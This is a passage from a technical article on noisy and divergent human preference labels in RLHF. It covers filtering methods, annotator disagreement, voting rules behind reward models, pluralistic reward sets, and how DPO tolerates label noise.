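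Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, had more success with flipping. Their method trains a helper model on about 50 pairs with trusted labels, then compares the perplexity of the two answers in every other pair. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model:

$$\text{PPLDiff} = \log \text{PPL}(\text{chosen}) - \log \text{PPL}(\text{rejected})$$

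A high value means the chosen answer is less likely than the rejected one according to the helper, which suggests a wrong label. The software fits two overlapping bell curves to these values, one for correct labels and one for wrong ones, and flips the labels beyond the point where the curves cross. It also retrains the helper on the clearest cases to separate the curves further.

This method handled noise better than earlier ones on OpenAssistant's data and a version of Anthropic's. But Kong and colleagues created the noise by reversing labels at random, so flipping could correct every wrong label. In real data, flipping a bad label won't necessarily correct it.

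### A few annotators and millions of pairs

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models from the company Skywork AI, is the most ambitious attempt to combine careful human annotation with the scale of AI. Liu and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the human work over about nine months.

Language models first described each pair of answers, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. The annotators corrected these descriptions, then compared the answers using guidelines for each type of task. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. If they could not tell which answer was better, they discarded the pair.

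The team then used these human labels to direct the AI labelling:

1. They trained a reward model and tested it on the human-labelled pairs.
2. For each pair, the software looked for similar unlabelled ones. It fetched up to eight if the reward model had been wrong, but only one if it had been right with 90% confidence.
3. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the software combined their votes.
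4. The team added the new labels to the training data and repeated the process, for eight rounds in all.

In a second stage, without further human work, they trained another reward model on the human-verified labels alone. A pair from the remaining millions could stay if its original label agreed with this model and with either the main reward model or the AI judges.

Curation made a large difference. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial data did not improve the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of a 16-million-pair mixture, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for that earlier model. Combining the popular public datasets without curation gave a slightly worse result than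 using the best single one.

In a smaller experiment on one round of labelling, filtering by AI alone improved the average score by 0.1 points and human filtering improved it by 2.3. A further test shows how much the working conditions mattered:

| What the human annotators had | Reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
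| Descriptions and guidelines as well | 72.1 |
| Search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 |

Annotators who saw only the two answers, as in most preference projects, improved the model by only 0.4 points. That gain could be chance, since the sets of pairs used in this test differed by up to 0.6 points beforehand. Annotators with tools and a clear procedure improved the model eight times as much, which suggests that a project should spend money on helping people check answers before it pays for more labels.

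The work was also cheap. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 human annotations a week, or roughly 100,000 in nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents each. That comes to $10,000 to $70,000, although some of the paper's authors annotated without pay.

These results are weaker evidence about volunteers than they seem. Liu and colleagues put all the pairs that people had originally labelled into the first stage, so the 12 million pairs that added nothing had labels from other sources, mostly language models. A large set of independent volunteer votes might do better. The benchmarks also contain mostly pairs with a clear winner, and the annotators had prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs, so the training data resembled the test data.

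More curated data kept improving the reward models, so volume still mattered. When the team flipped the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, the average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. This contradicts the PrefCleanBench result, perhaps because this filter was better at finding labels that were wrong. In a check, 92% of the flipped labels agreed with human judgement.

### Sending only the hard pairs to people

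If AI judges handle easy pairs well, people can concentrate on the rest. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Anthropic's dataset and OpenAI's Reddit summaries. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels scored the responses. The pairs were then sorted by reward gap, which is the score of the response GPT-4o preferred minus the score of the other. The software kept the labels with the largest positive gaps and flipped those with the most negative ones. People labelled a batch of the doubtful pairs in between, the reward model was retrained with each human label counted four times, and the process repeated.

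With human labels for only 6% of Anthropic's pairs, the reward model's accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. For the Reddit summaries it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with 7%. Without any human labels, repeating the cycle achieved almost nothing. Xu and colleagues then trained a small language model with DPO on each set of labels and had another AI judge compare it with the SFT version:

| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, Anthropic's data | Win rate, Reddit summaries |
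|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels on doubtful pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels for all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Corrected human labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing which pairs humans labeled clearly helped, since the same number of human labels on random pairs achieved much less. It even worked better than having humans label every pair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to leaving noisy examples out of the reward model's training.

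But the "human" labels in this study came from the existing datasets, and no annotator labelled anything new. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels, flipped those that conflicted with its predictions (25% of Anthropic's and 20% of the Reddit ones), and treated the result as the truth. Their simulated annotators therefore never made a mistake on the doubtful pairs, and their answers fitted what a reward model can learn.

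Real people, including OpenAI's own researchers, agree least on the hardest pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the original labels cluster among the pairs their method selects and would have spread through later rounds. They expect annotators to make fewer mistakes when they have fewer pairs to label, which is plausible, but they did not test it. A project that adopts this approach should probably spend the money it saves on several votes or on expert opinions for each hard pair.

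### What filters throw away

Every filter compares a label with some other judgement and flags the label as suspect when the two differ, but sometimes the label is right. Suppose a horticulturist rejects a fluent answer about yellowing tomato leaves because it recommends a harmful dose of fertiliser. Five of six reward models score the fluent answer higher, so the majority filter deletes the pair. The dataset loses a correction that the models needed, yet looks more consistent. Yeh and Li had no set of verified labels, so they could not count how often this happened. Liu and colleagues also warn that not all the pairs they discarded were wrong or useless.

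Filters can remove legitimate tastes in the same way. Suppose 70% of gardeners prefer a quick fix and 30% prefer the full list of causes. A reward model trained on all their labels can learn that split as a score difference of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. If a filter removes the minority's labels, every remaining label favours the quick fix, and training keeps pushing the scores further apart, as if all the gardeners had agreed.

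Defenders of filtering can reply that mixed preferences also do harm. When Liu and colleagues combined pairs with opposite preferences in early experiments, their reward models tended to learn superficial features such as formatting. But the team concedes that its fixed guidelines may miss minority preferences and that a single reward model may not capture what different people want. Similarly, OpenAI wrote in its post about the 2020 project that researchers could decide what makes a good summary, but that their labels were probably the wrong standard where people disagree about how a model should behave. In those cases, it said, the people affected should help set the standard.

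## The case for keeping disagreement, and the doubt whether answers are preferences

Voting and filtering treat a vote against the majority as a probable mistake. This works when one answer is wrong, but many requests have no single best answer. If three annotators choose a short reply and a fourth chooses a long one, all four may have correctly reported what they want. The developer can learn from the fourth vote that some users like more detail, and outvoting or deleting it makes the model worse for those users. How much this matters depends on how many split votes come from differences in taste or values and how many come from carelessness.

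### Why annotators split

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) studied this question using the separate votes in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as split if annotators chose different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split. They then read samples of the split pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

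| Class | Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt is ambiguous | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
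| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts, broken output and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

In one pair of answers, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer is 356 words long while the other is 53. In another pair, a user tells the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer describes how robust and scalable the server is, while the other shows a command prompt and waits for input. Annotators can reasonably disagree about which answer is better in either pair.

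Errors contributed to at most a quarter of the split pairs, which is the best evidence that dissent is often legitimate. But the shares come from at most 150 pairs per dataset, and the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. They also did not report how often the answers differed in length when everyone agreed. Two chatbot answers usually differ in length, so some splits may instead have come from a careless reader or a mistake that the researchers also missed.

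Ordinary reward models' scores do not show which pairs of answers people disagree about. Ideally, a model would give two answers similar scores when people are divided, so a small gap would indicate disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested how well the gap separated pairs with strong disagreement from pairs with agreement, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every individual vote instead of the majority label did not help, and two much larger published models did no better.

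The researchers then trained a model that gives each answer a bell curve instead of a single score. A wide curve means people disagree about the answer. This model scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it was as accurate at predicting which answer people preferred. So reward models can learn something about disagreement, but even this one would often mistake a divided pair for an agreed one.

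AI judges have a similar problem. On MultiPref, a language model picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When people were split between an answer that complied with a request and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A model that refuses less often, as OpenAssistant did, can therefore gain an advantage in automatic comparisons on questions people disagree about.

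### How a 60–40 split produces one winner

Suppose 60% of gardeners want the quick fix for yellowing tomato leaves (answer A) and 40% want the full list of causes (answer B). If the developer takes a majority vote before training, the data record only that A is better. If the developer keeps every vote, the reward model can learn the split as a score gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But RLHF then magnifies the gap. With the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model, the ideal result of training is

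$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{ref}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $\beta$, as before, is the strength of that penalty. If the reference copy gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives them in these proportions:

| $\beta$ | Quick fix (A) | Full list (B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% |

With a weak penalty, the minority almost never gets the answer it wants. This is worse if the same people lose every time. If preferences on different questions are unrelated, everyone gets their way about 60% of the time, but if the same 40% of users always want more detail, they almost always lose. The model's overall approval is about 60% in both cases, so an average win rate would not show the difference.

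Giving A and B in proportion to the votes is not clearly better. The majority would get its preferred answer 60% of the time and the minority 40%, so overall satisfaction would fall from 60% to 52%. The model can satisfy both groups only if users tell it what they want or it learns this from earlier conversations.

### A reward model as a voting rule

When annotators want different things, training a reward model requires deciding whose preferences count. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats this as a voting problem. With unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by the Borda rule, which scores each answer by the average share of people who prefer it to another candidate. This is because training adjusts each answer's score until its average predicted win rate equals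 its actual one, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher score.

This rule can overrule a majority. Suppose the candidates are the quick fix, the full list, and a copy of the full list with a typo. Sixty per cent of people rank them in that order. The other 40% put the full list first, the copy second and the quick fix last. The shares of people who prefer each answer are:

| Answer | Against the quick fix | Against the full list | Against the copy | Average |
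|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick fix | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Full list | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Copy with a typo | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The full list wins, although 60% of people prefer the quick fix. A fitted Bradley–Terry model would predict that 58% prefer the full list. Many projects instead take a majority vote on each pair before training, which looks like routine data cleaning. The model then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many contests each answer wins, and it favours the quick fix.

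Without the copy, the quick fix would win 60–40 under either rule, so adding a slightly worse version of the full list is enough to put the full list first. Voting theorists say that a rule that allows this lacks clone robustness. This is a practical problem because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues (2026) describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer still has to decide how to measure similarity.

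A reward model can even rank two answers in the opposite order from every voter. Real models apply the same parameters to all answers, so they cannot score each one independently. For example, a crude model might score answers only by length. Everyone prefers a 60-word answer to a 50-word one because it includes a useful warning, and everyone prefers both to a 300-word ramble. The model fits these votes best by rewarding brevity, so it ranks the 50-word answer first. The survey presents a proof that such failures are possible for any reward model that adds up fixed features of the text, and cites an extension to more flexible models. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

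Votes also don't record how much people care. If 60 people slightly prefer the quick fix and 40 badly need the full list, the count is the same as if everyone cared equally. So a developer who wants to do the most good overall can't reliably identify the best answer from comparisons alone.

One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, skips the scores and looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats in the pairwise votes. In the earlier example of seven ballots whose majorities formed a cycle, ranked pairs put A first by overruling the narrowest majority. Nash learning would give A and C three times out of seven each, and B once. But when voters split 60–40 between two answers, it always gives the majority's choice, so the minority never gets the answer it prefers.

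### Matching the shares of votes

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, replace the single reward model with a small set of them. Each model has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The aim is for the weight behind each answer to match the share of people who prefer it. In symbols, the set's prediction and its permitted error are

$$\hat p(x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j\, \mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p - p^*)^2\big] \le \varepsilon$$

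$r_j$ is one of the $k$ reward models and $\alpha_j$ is its weight. The bracketed term is 1 if that model scores $y_1$ higher and 0 otherwise, $p^*$ is the share of people who prefer $y_1$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest average squared error the developer will accept. For the gardeners, a single reward model that scores A higher has an error of $(1-0.6)^2$, or 0.16. With two models, the error is zero if the one weighted 0.6 scores A higher and the one weighted 0.4 scores the other answer higher.

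The models need not correspond to real groups of people, so the method works without annotator identities, which many datasets lack. A perfect set can be impractical to compute, but the researchers prove that a small set can come close. The number of models needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the number of annotators.

They build the set one model at a time. The first learns from the vote shares, so its target for the gardeners is 0.6 instead of 1. The next learns from the part of each share that the first left unexplained, and the software then recalculates all the weights. On four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two to four models matched the votes better than any single model that always makes a firm choice could have. The gains tapered off after about six models.

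That is a low bar, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express a 60–40 split through a score gap of 0.41, which the benchmark does not take into account. The researchers argue that the order of the scores largely determines what a language model learns, which is plausible when the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak. They had their reward models rank 100 sampled answers to each of 50 prompts and found that the rankings differed, but they did not train language models on their sets of reward models or ask people to judge the results.

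A bigger concern is that the method preserves annotators' mistakes along with their tastes. If an invented link fools 30% of annotators, a well-calibrated set of models gives 30% of its weight to models that score invented links highly. Halpern and colleagues (2025) show that developers can remove models that depart from the majority view with a limited loss of accuracy. That would exclude the annotators who were fooled, but it could also exclude people with unusual values.

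The target shares are also uncertain when few people vote. If the population is split 60–40 and four people judge the pair, their votes will tie 35% of the time, and 18% of the time a majority will choose the less popular answer.

A developer with such a set could train a language model for each reward model. The developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random. For contested topics, the researchers say that a neutral answer or a refusal may be safer than reflecting public opinion.

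### Recording who prefers what

To learn what different people want, developers need to know who gave each rating. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 crowd workers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described themselves and their values, then held about six conversations each with language models. Two conversations could be about anything, two had to be about something important to the participant, and two had to be about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

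Kirk and colleagues gave participants no guidelines about what makes an answer good, whereas LAION gave OpenAssistant's volunteers detailed ranking rules. They told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer, so that length would not dominate the ratings. The project included samples from Britain and the United States that roughly match the census. But all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

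PRISM can show that people with different backgrounds rate answers differently. However, participants wrote their own prompts, so usually only one person judged each set of answers. If a religious participant and a secular one give different ratings, the cause may be the questions, the answers or the participants' values.

Meta's Community Alignment dataset addresses this by giving many people the same prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and 44% of the comparisons include a written reason. Meta trained the annotators, tested their attention and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, so the dataset shows what contractors, rather than volunteers, can produce.

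Before collecting this data, Meta's researchers surveyed a separate group of about 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among answers that ranged from traditional to secular, or from emphasizing security to emphasizing self-expression. Their choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, whose answers in English were nearly all secular and self-expressive. Those answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

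The similarity of the models' answers limits what any vote can reveal. Suppose a grieving user wants a reply that draws on religious faith, but all four candidates offer secular comfort. The user has to choose one, and the dataset records a preference for secular comfort. When the researchers sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, the set included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four answers that represented diverse values raised this to 60%.

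They also tested whether the more varied answers improved training, using PRISM's prompts and GPT-4o in place of human annotators. With ordinary answers, fine-tuning hardly moved the models toward any of the chosen values. With varied answers, the fine-tuned models beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o both labelled the data and judged the results, this shows that varied candidates make preferences easier to learn, but not that people like the resulting models. OpenAssistant's human-written replies may have had an advantage in variety, although most of the contributors it surveyed were young men.

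Some of the apparent variety in the survey participants' values may be noise. Each participant judged 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned the two value scales, so each person's position on a scale rests on roughly seven choices or fewer. With so few choices, someone who chose at random could easily end up away from the middle.

### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotators give answers without having a preference. They draw on survey research from the 1960s, which found that people asked the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. If that also happens in preference data, giving every dissenting vote a place in the model would preserve noise as if it were real disagreement.

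They tested this on PRISM, where some participants happened to rate the same answer to the same message more than once. In 44 cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers sorted these cases into four categories:

| Category | What it means | Example and scores | Share | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 57% | Exclude it or give it less weight |
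| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 32% | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | The person misreads the task or the answer | A reply that only repeated the question: 47 and 1 | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, though it may be unsettled | Agreement with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 2% | Train on it |

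The paper proposes four tests to separate them. Developers can ask the same question again later, change its wording, swap the order of the answers, or check whether someone takes a similar position on related questions. None of these tests detects people who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways. Finding them requires other methods, such as interviews.

The examples don't show how common the problem is, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. They classified the cases largely by topic, and treated every inconsistency about a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw no basis for a preference. Yet PRISM showed up to four opening answers side by side, so someone might reasonably rate the same greeting lower next to a better one. The paper also gives both 19.9% and 54.9% as the share of PRISM's similar pairs that received inconsistent scores. A person's scores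 can also change without changing which of two answers they prefer.

The two best-known results of Ghafouri and colleagues come from a different dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of requests to an AI from 0 to 100. For each person and topic, the researchers divided the variance of the ratings by the variance expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. They treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency and split the annotators at the median.

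The more consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The paper's abstract describes this gap as a shift caused by filtering, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points, if both halves supplied equal numbers of ratings.

To measure how filtering out inconsistent annotators affects majority votes, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and labelled the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering flipped the result for 18.6% of prompts. Their appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when using only the consistent half of annotators and 11 when using only the inconsistent half, but gives no total to check the percentage against. Since using either half changed some results, part of the effect may come from having fewer people to draw from. A comparison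 with random halves would show how much.

The filter may also remove careful annotators. Suppose one person rates every request about computer security at 90, while another gives 20 to a student testing an app and 90 to someone stealing passwords. The second person paid more attention to the requests, but their ratings vary more within the topic and so can look less consistent. This could help explain why "consistent" annotators found more content harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown whether such filtering improves a reward model.

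Ratings of requests that meant the same thing but used different words are better evidence of instability. About 17% of these ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. Only three pairs of requests were equivalent in this way, as judged by one researcher, but a gap of 100 points is hard to explain as a considered view.

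### Telling values from noise

A single vote from each person can't distinguish a real division from indecision. Three very different populations can all produce a 60–40 split:

| Population | First vote | Same choice when asked again |
|---|---|---|
| 60% always prefer A, 40% always prefer B | 60–40 | 100% |
| 20% always prefer A, the rest guess | 60–40 | 60% |
| Everyone chooses A with a probability of 60% | 60–40 | 52% |

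The most useful test is to have the same people choose again after a delay, with the answers in the opposite order. If they make the same choices, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Halpern and colleagues (2026) reach a related conclusion from theory. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that doesn't care from one that is evenly and strongly divided, but two comparisons per person can, under fairly mild conditions.

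Consistency doesn't prove that a choice reflects someone's values, because a person who believes an invented link is real will choose the answer containing it again. The developer can tell that person the link is dead and repeat the question. If the choice changes, the first one was a mistake. Someone who still wants the full list of causes after seeing all the relevant facts probably has a different preference, especially if they also choose detailed answers to other questions.

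The available datasets allow only some of these checks:

| Dataset | People who judged the same item | What it can show about one person's consistency |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | Usually three, with only the merged ranking released | Nothing |
| MultiPref | Four | Similar choices across different pairs |
| HelpSteer2 | Several, but without identities | Nothing |
| PRISM | Usually one | A few accidental repeats, and ratings across about six conversations |
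| PluriHarms | Up to 100 | Ratings of similar requests in different words |
| Community Alignment | At least ten for 2,582 prompts | Similar choices across a median of 67 comparisons, many with reasons |

Community Alignment is the best of these for finding differences in values, but its creators describe no repeated questions. Adding some would be cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a project with 10,000 labels would cost $250 at 50 cents each. However, they recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, which suits hired annotators better than volunteers. OpenAssistant's volunteers averaged about 46 tasks each, so 15 repeats would have been about a third of the average volunteer's work.

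## How much noise training tolerates, and where to spend the votes

Asking people the same question twice shows how reliable they are, but it uses votes that could have gone to new pairs. Whether a project can skip such checks depends on how much noise training tolerates. If one unchecked vote per pair is good enough, most of the effort should go into new pairs.

### Why random mistakes average out

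Because all the pairs adjust the same parameters, a reward model learns from what similar pairs have in common. Suppose 100 pairs each compare an answer that explains how to test the soil with one that doesn't, and the answer with the explanation is always better. If each pair gets one vote and 30% of the votes are wrong at random, the answers with the explanation win by about 70 to 30, a margin of 40. Chance typically moves that margin by about 9, so the model will almost certainly learn to prefer answers with the explanation. One vote on each of 100 similar pairs therefore amounts to 100 votes on whether such explanations help.

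If the noise rate is $\varepsilon$, the expected margin for the correct side is a share $1-2\varepsilon$ of the votes. With 100 pairs at 45% noise, that is only 10 votes, and chance shifts the margin by about as much, so the majority is wrong roughly one time in six. About 1,600 pairs are needed to make the result nearly as reliable as it was with 100 pairs at 30% noise. The number of pairs needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is about 6 times as many as with clean labels at 30% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

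*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves a version of this for DPO and related methods. If the model can easily tell the two kinds of example apart, the noise rate it tolerates approaches 50% as the number of pairs grows. Otherwise, it needs many more pairs. The proof covers a simple task in which the model chooses between two one-word answers, and assumes the model's internal representations of the examples cluster around two directions.

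Their experiments used a similar task, with statements that either fit a given character trait or don't. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters tolerated more noise on the trait they separated more clearly. An 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to follow instructions was the most robust, and the 3-billion-parameter model was the least. Better models may therefore tolerate noisier labels, although comparing two chatbot answers is harder than this task.

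The averaging works only if the mistakes have no common direction, so more pairs won't correct a shared weakness for links that look real.

### Adding noise on purpose

Gao and colleagues measured the effect of noise by adding it in controlled amounts:

1. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying in Anthropic's helpfulness conversations.
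2. For each task, they trained a reward model with 11 billion parameters on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth.
3. The small model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team grouped them at random into four pairs.
4. Software labelled the pairs using the reference reward model's scores, with noise added.
5. The team trained the small model on these labels with DPO. The reference reward model then compared its answers with those of the SFT version.

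The experiments tested three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. Stochastic noise flips labels more often when two answers have similar scores. It chooses A over B with probability $\sigma\big((r(A)-r(B))/\gamma\big)$, where $r$ is an answer's score and a larger $\gamma$ makes the choices more random. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each answer's score before comparing them, to imitate an imprecise reward model.

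When the noise rate was below 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. On both tasks, the trained model still won more than half the comparisons at 45% noise. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it did worse than the SFT version. The three kinds of noise were about equally harmful.

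This pattern fits the averaging argument. Raising the noise from 30% to 40% quadruples the number of pairs needed, and raising it from 40% to 45% quadruples that number again. A dataset that is comfortably large at 30% noise can therefore be far too small at 45%.

When $\gamma$ is 1 in the stochastic noise settings, the simulated annotator follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. It would still disagree with the reference reward model on 20 to 25% of the Reddit pairs and just under 30% of Anthropic's, mostly on close calls. Published noise rates in this range therefore don't prove that annotators were careless.

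Gao and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by keeping the model closer to the reference copy and by using dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Neither helped, and dropout made the results clearly worse. Removing pairs with similar scores helped against stochastic and Gaussian noise, even when it removed more than half the data. It did not help against random noise, which affects clear pairs as often as close ones. However, this filtering used the reference model's scores, which a real project would not have.

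The 45% figure is probably too optimistic for a volunteer project. The same reward model determined the correct preferences, generated the labels and scored the results, so the small model was trained on exactly what the scoring rewarded. The starting model was also weak, which left plenty of room for improvement. The experiment may have used ten times as many pairs as OpenAssistant's roughly 31,000, since the Reddit training set had 93,000 entries and each prompt had four pairs. Most importantly, the simulated mistakes were independent, so the experiment could not test what happens when annotators tend to make the same mistakes.

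### Newer tests on larger models

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, ran a similar test with human labels and a separate judge. They reversed 0, 20 or 40% of the labels at random, trained two newer models with DPO and had GPT-5 compare them with their SFT versions. The win rates were:

| Model and dataset | No labels reversed | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
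|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Anthropic's conversations | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Anthropic's conversations | 75.4% | 68.2% | 58.2% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, Reddit summaries | 73.9% | 65.4% | 54.5% |

The original labels already contained mistakes, so the true noise rates were higher than those in the column headings. Im and Li cite estimates of more than 25% for Anthropic's data. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong, reversing 40% at random would bring the total to only 45%, because some reversals would correct mistakes. DPO still helped in every case, which supports Gao and colleagues' main result on models two to four times as large.

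Noisy labels did more harm when they were used to train a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 20 answers from the SFT model, then compared the pick with that model's usual answer. For Qwen on Anthropic's data, the pick's win rate fell from 63.4% with the original labels to 55.5% and then 43.9% as noise increased. At the highest noise level, using the SFT model's usual answer would have been better. Picking from 20 answers gives a bad reward model many chances to overrate one and choose it.

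These studies reversed labels only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and the 8-billion-parameter models were tested only on Im and Li's simple task. It is still uncertain how much label noise much larger models can tolerate.

### Correcting the loss for noise

If developers know the noise rate, they can build it into the loss. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call their version rDPO. Let $L(w,l)$ be the ordinary DPO loss for a label that prefers $w$ to $l$, and $L(l,w)$ the loss for the opposite label. The goal is a corrected loss $\hat L$ whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. Either answer could be the better one, which gives two equations:

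$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(l,w) = L(w,l)$$
$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(l,w) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(w,l) = L(l,w)$$

Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, eliminates $\hat L(l,w)$ and leaves

$$\hat L(w,l) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

For the tomato answers, at a noise rate of 20%, the correction changes the loss for a correct label from 0.31 to −0.02 and the loss for a flipped label from 1.31 to 1.65. Four correct labels and one flipped label then have an average loss of 0.31, the same as five correct labels without the correction.

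Label smoothing, an older remedy, uses the same two terms but adds them:

$$L_{smooth}(w,l) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

Label smoothing makes the model less certain about every label, but random flips already make good and bad answers look more alike. If the true gap is 1 and a fifth of the labels are flipped, training with the ordinary loss gives a gap of 0.57 even with unlimited data. Smoothing shrinks it further, to 0.34, while the corrected loss restores it to 1. All three losses keep the answers in the right order, so the difference matters most when the data are limited.

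Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a model meant to complete film reviews positively. With 40% of the labels flipped, the average positivity score was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with rDPO, which was as high as with clean labels. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's data without adding noise. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 46% compared with the SFT version, label smoothing by 39% and rDPO by 51%.

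The correction doesn't recover the information the flips destroyed. According to Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis, rDPO still needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO does with clean labels. It also increases every label's influence on the model, including that of the wrong labels, and depends on the correct labels outnumbering them.

The method also needs the correct noise rate. If 10% of the labels are flipped but the developer assumes 30%, the model learns a gap of 3.2 where the true gap is 1, so its predictions are far too confident. The developer can't work out the rate from the votes alone, because a 70–30 split can come from different tastes or from misclicks.

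In practice, developers try several values for the assumed noise rate and keep the one that works best. On Anthropic's data, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rates from 10 to 40% and got the best results with 10%, far below the 37% of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with its crowd workers. Ray Chowdhury's team chose 10% using held-out labels from the same dataset, which also contain mistakes, so the best setting does not measure the noise rate.

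### When the noise rate is unknown

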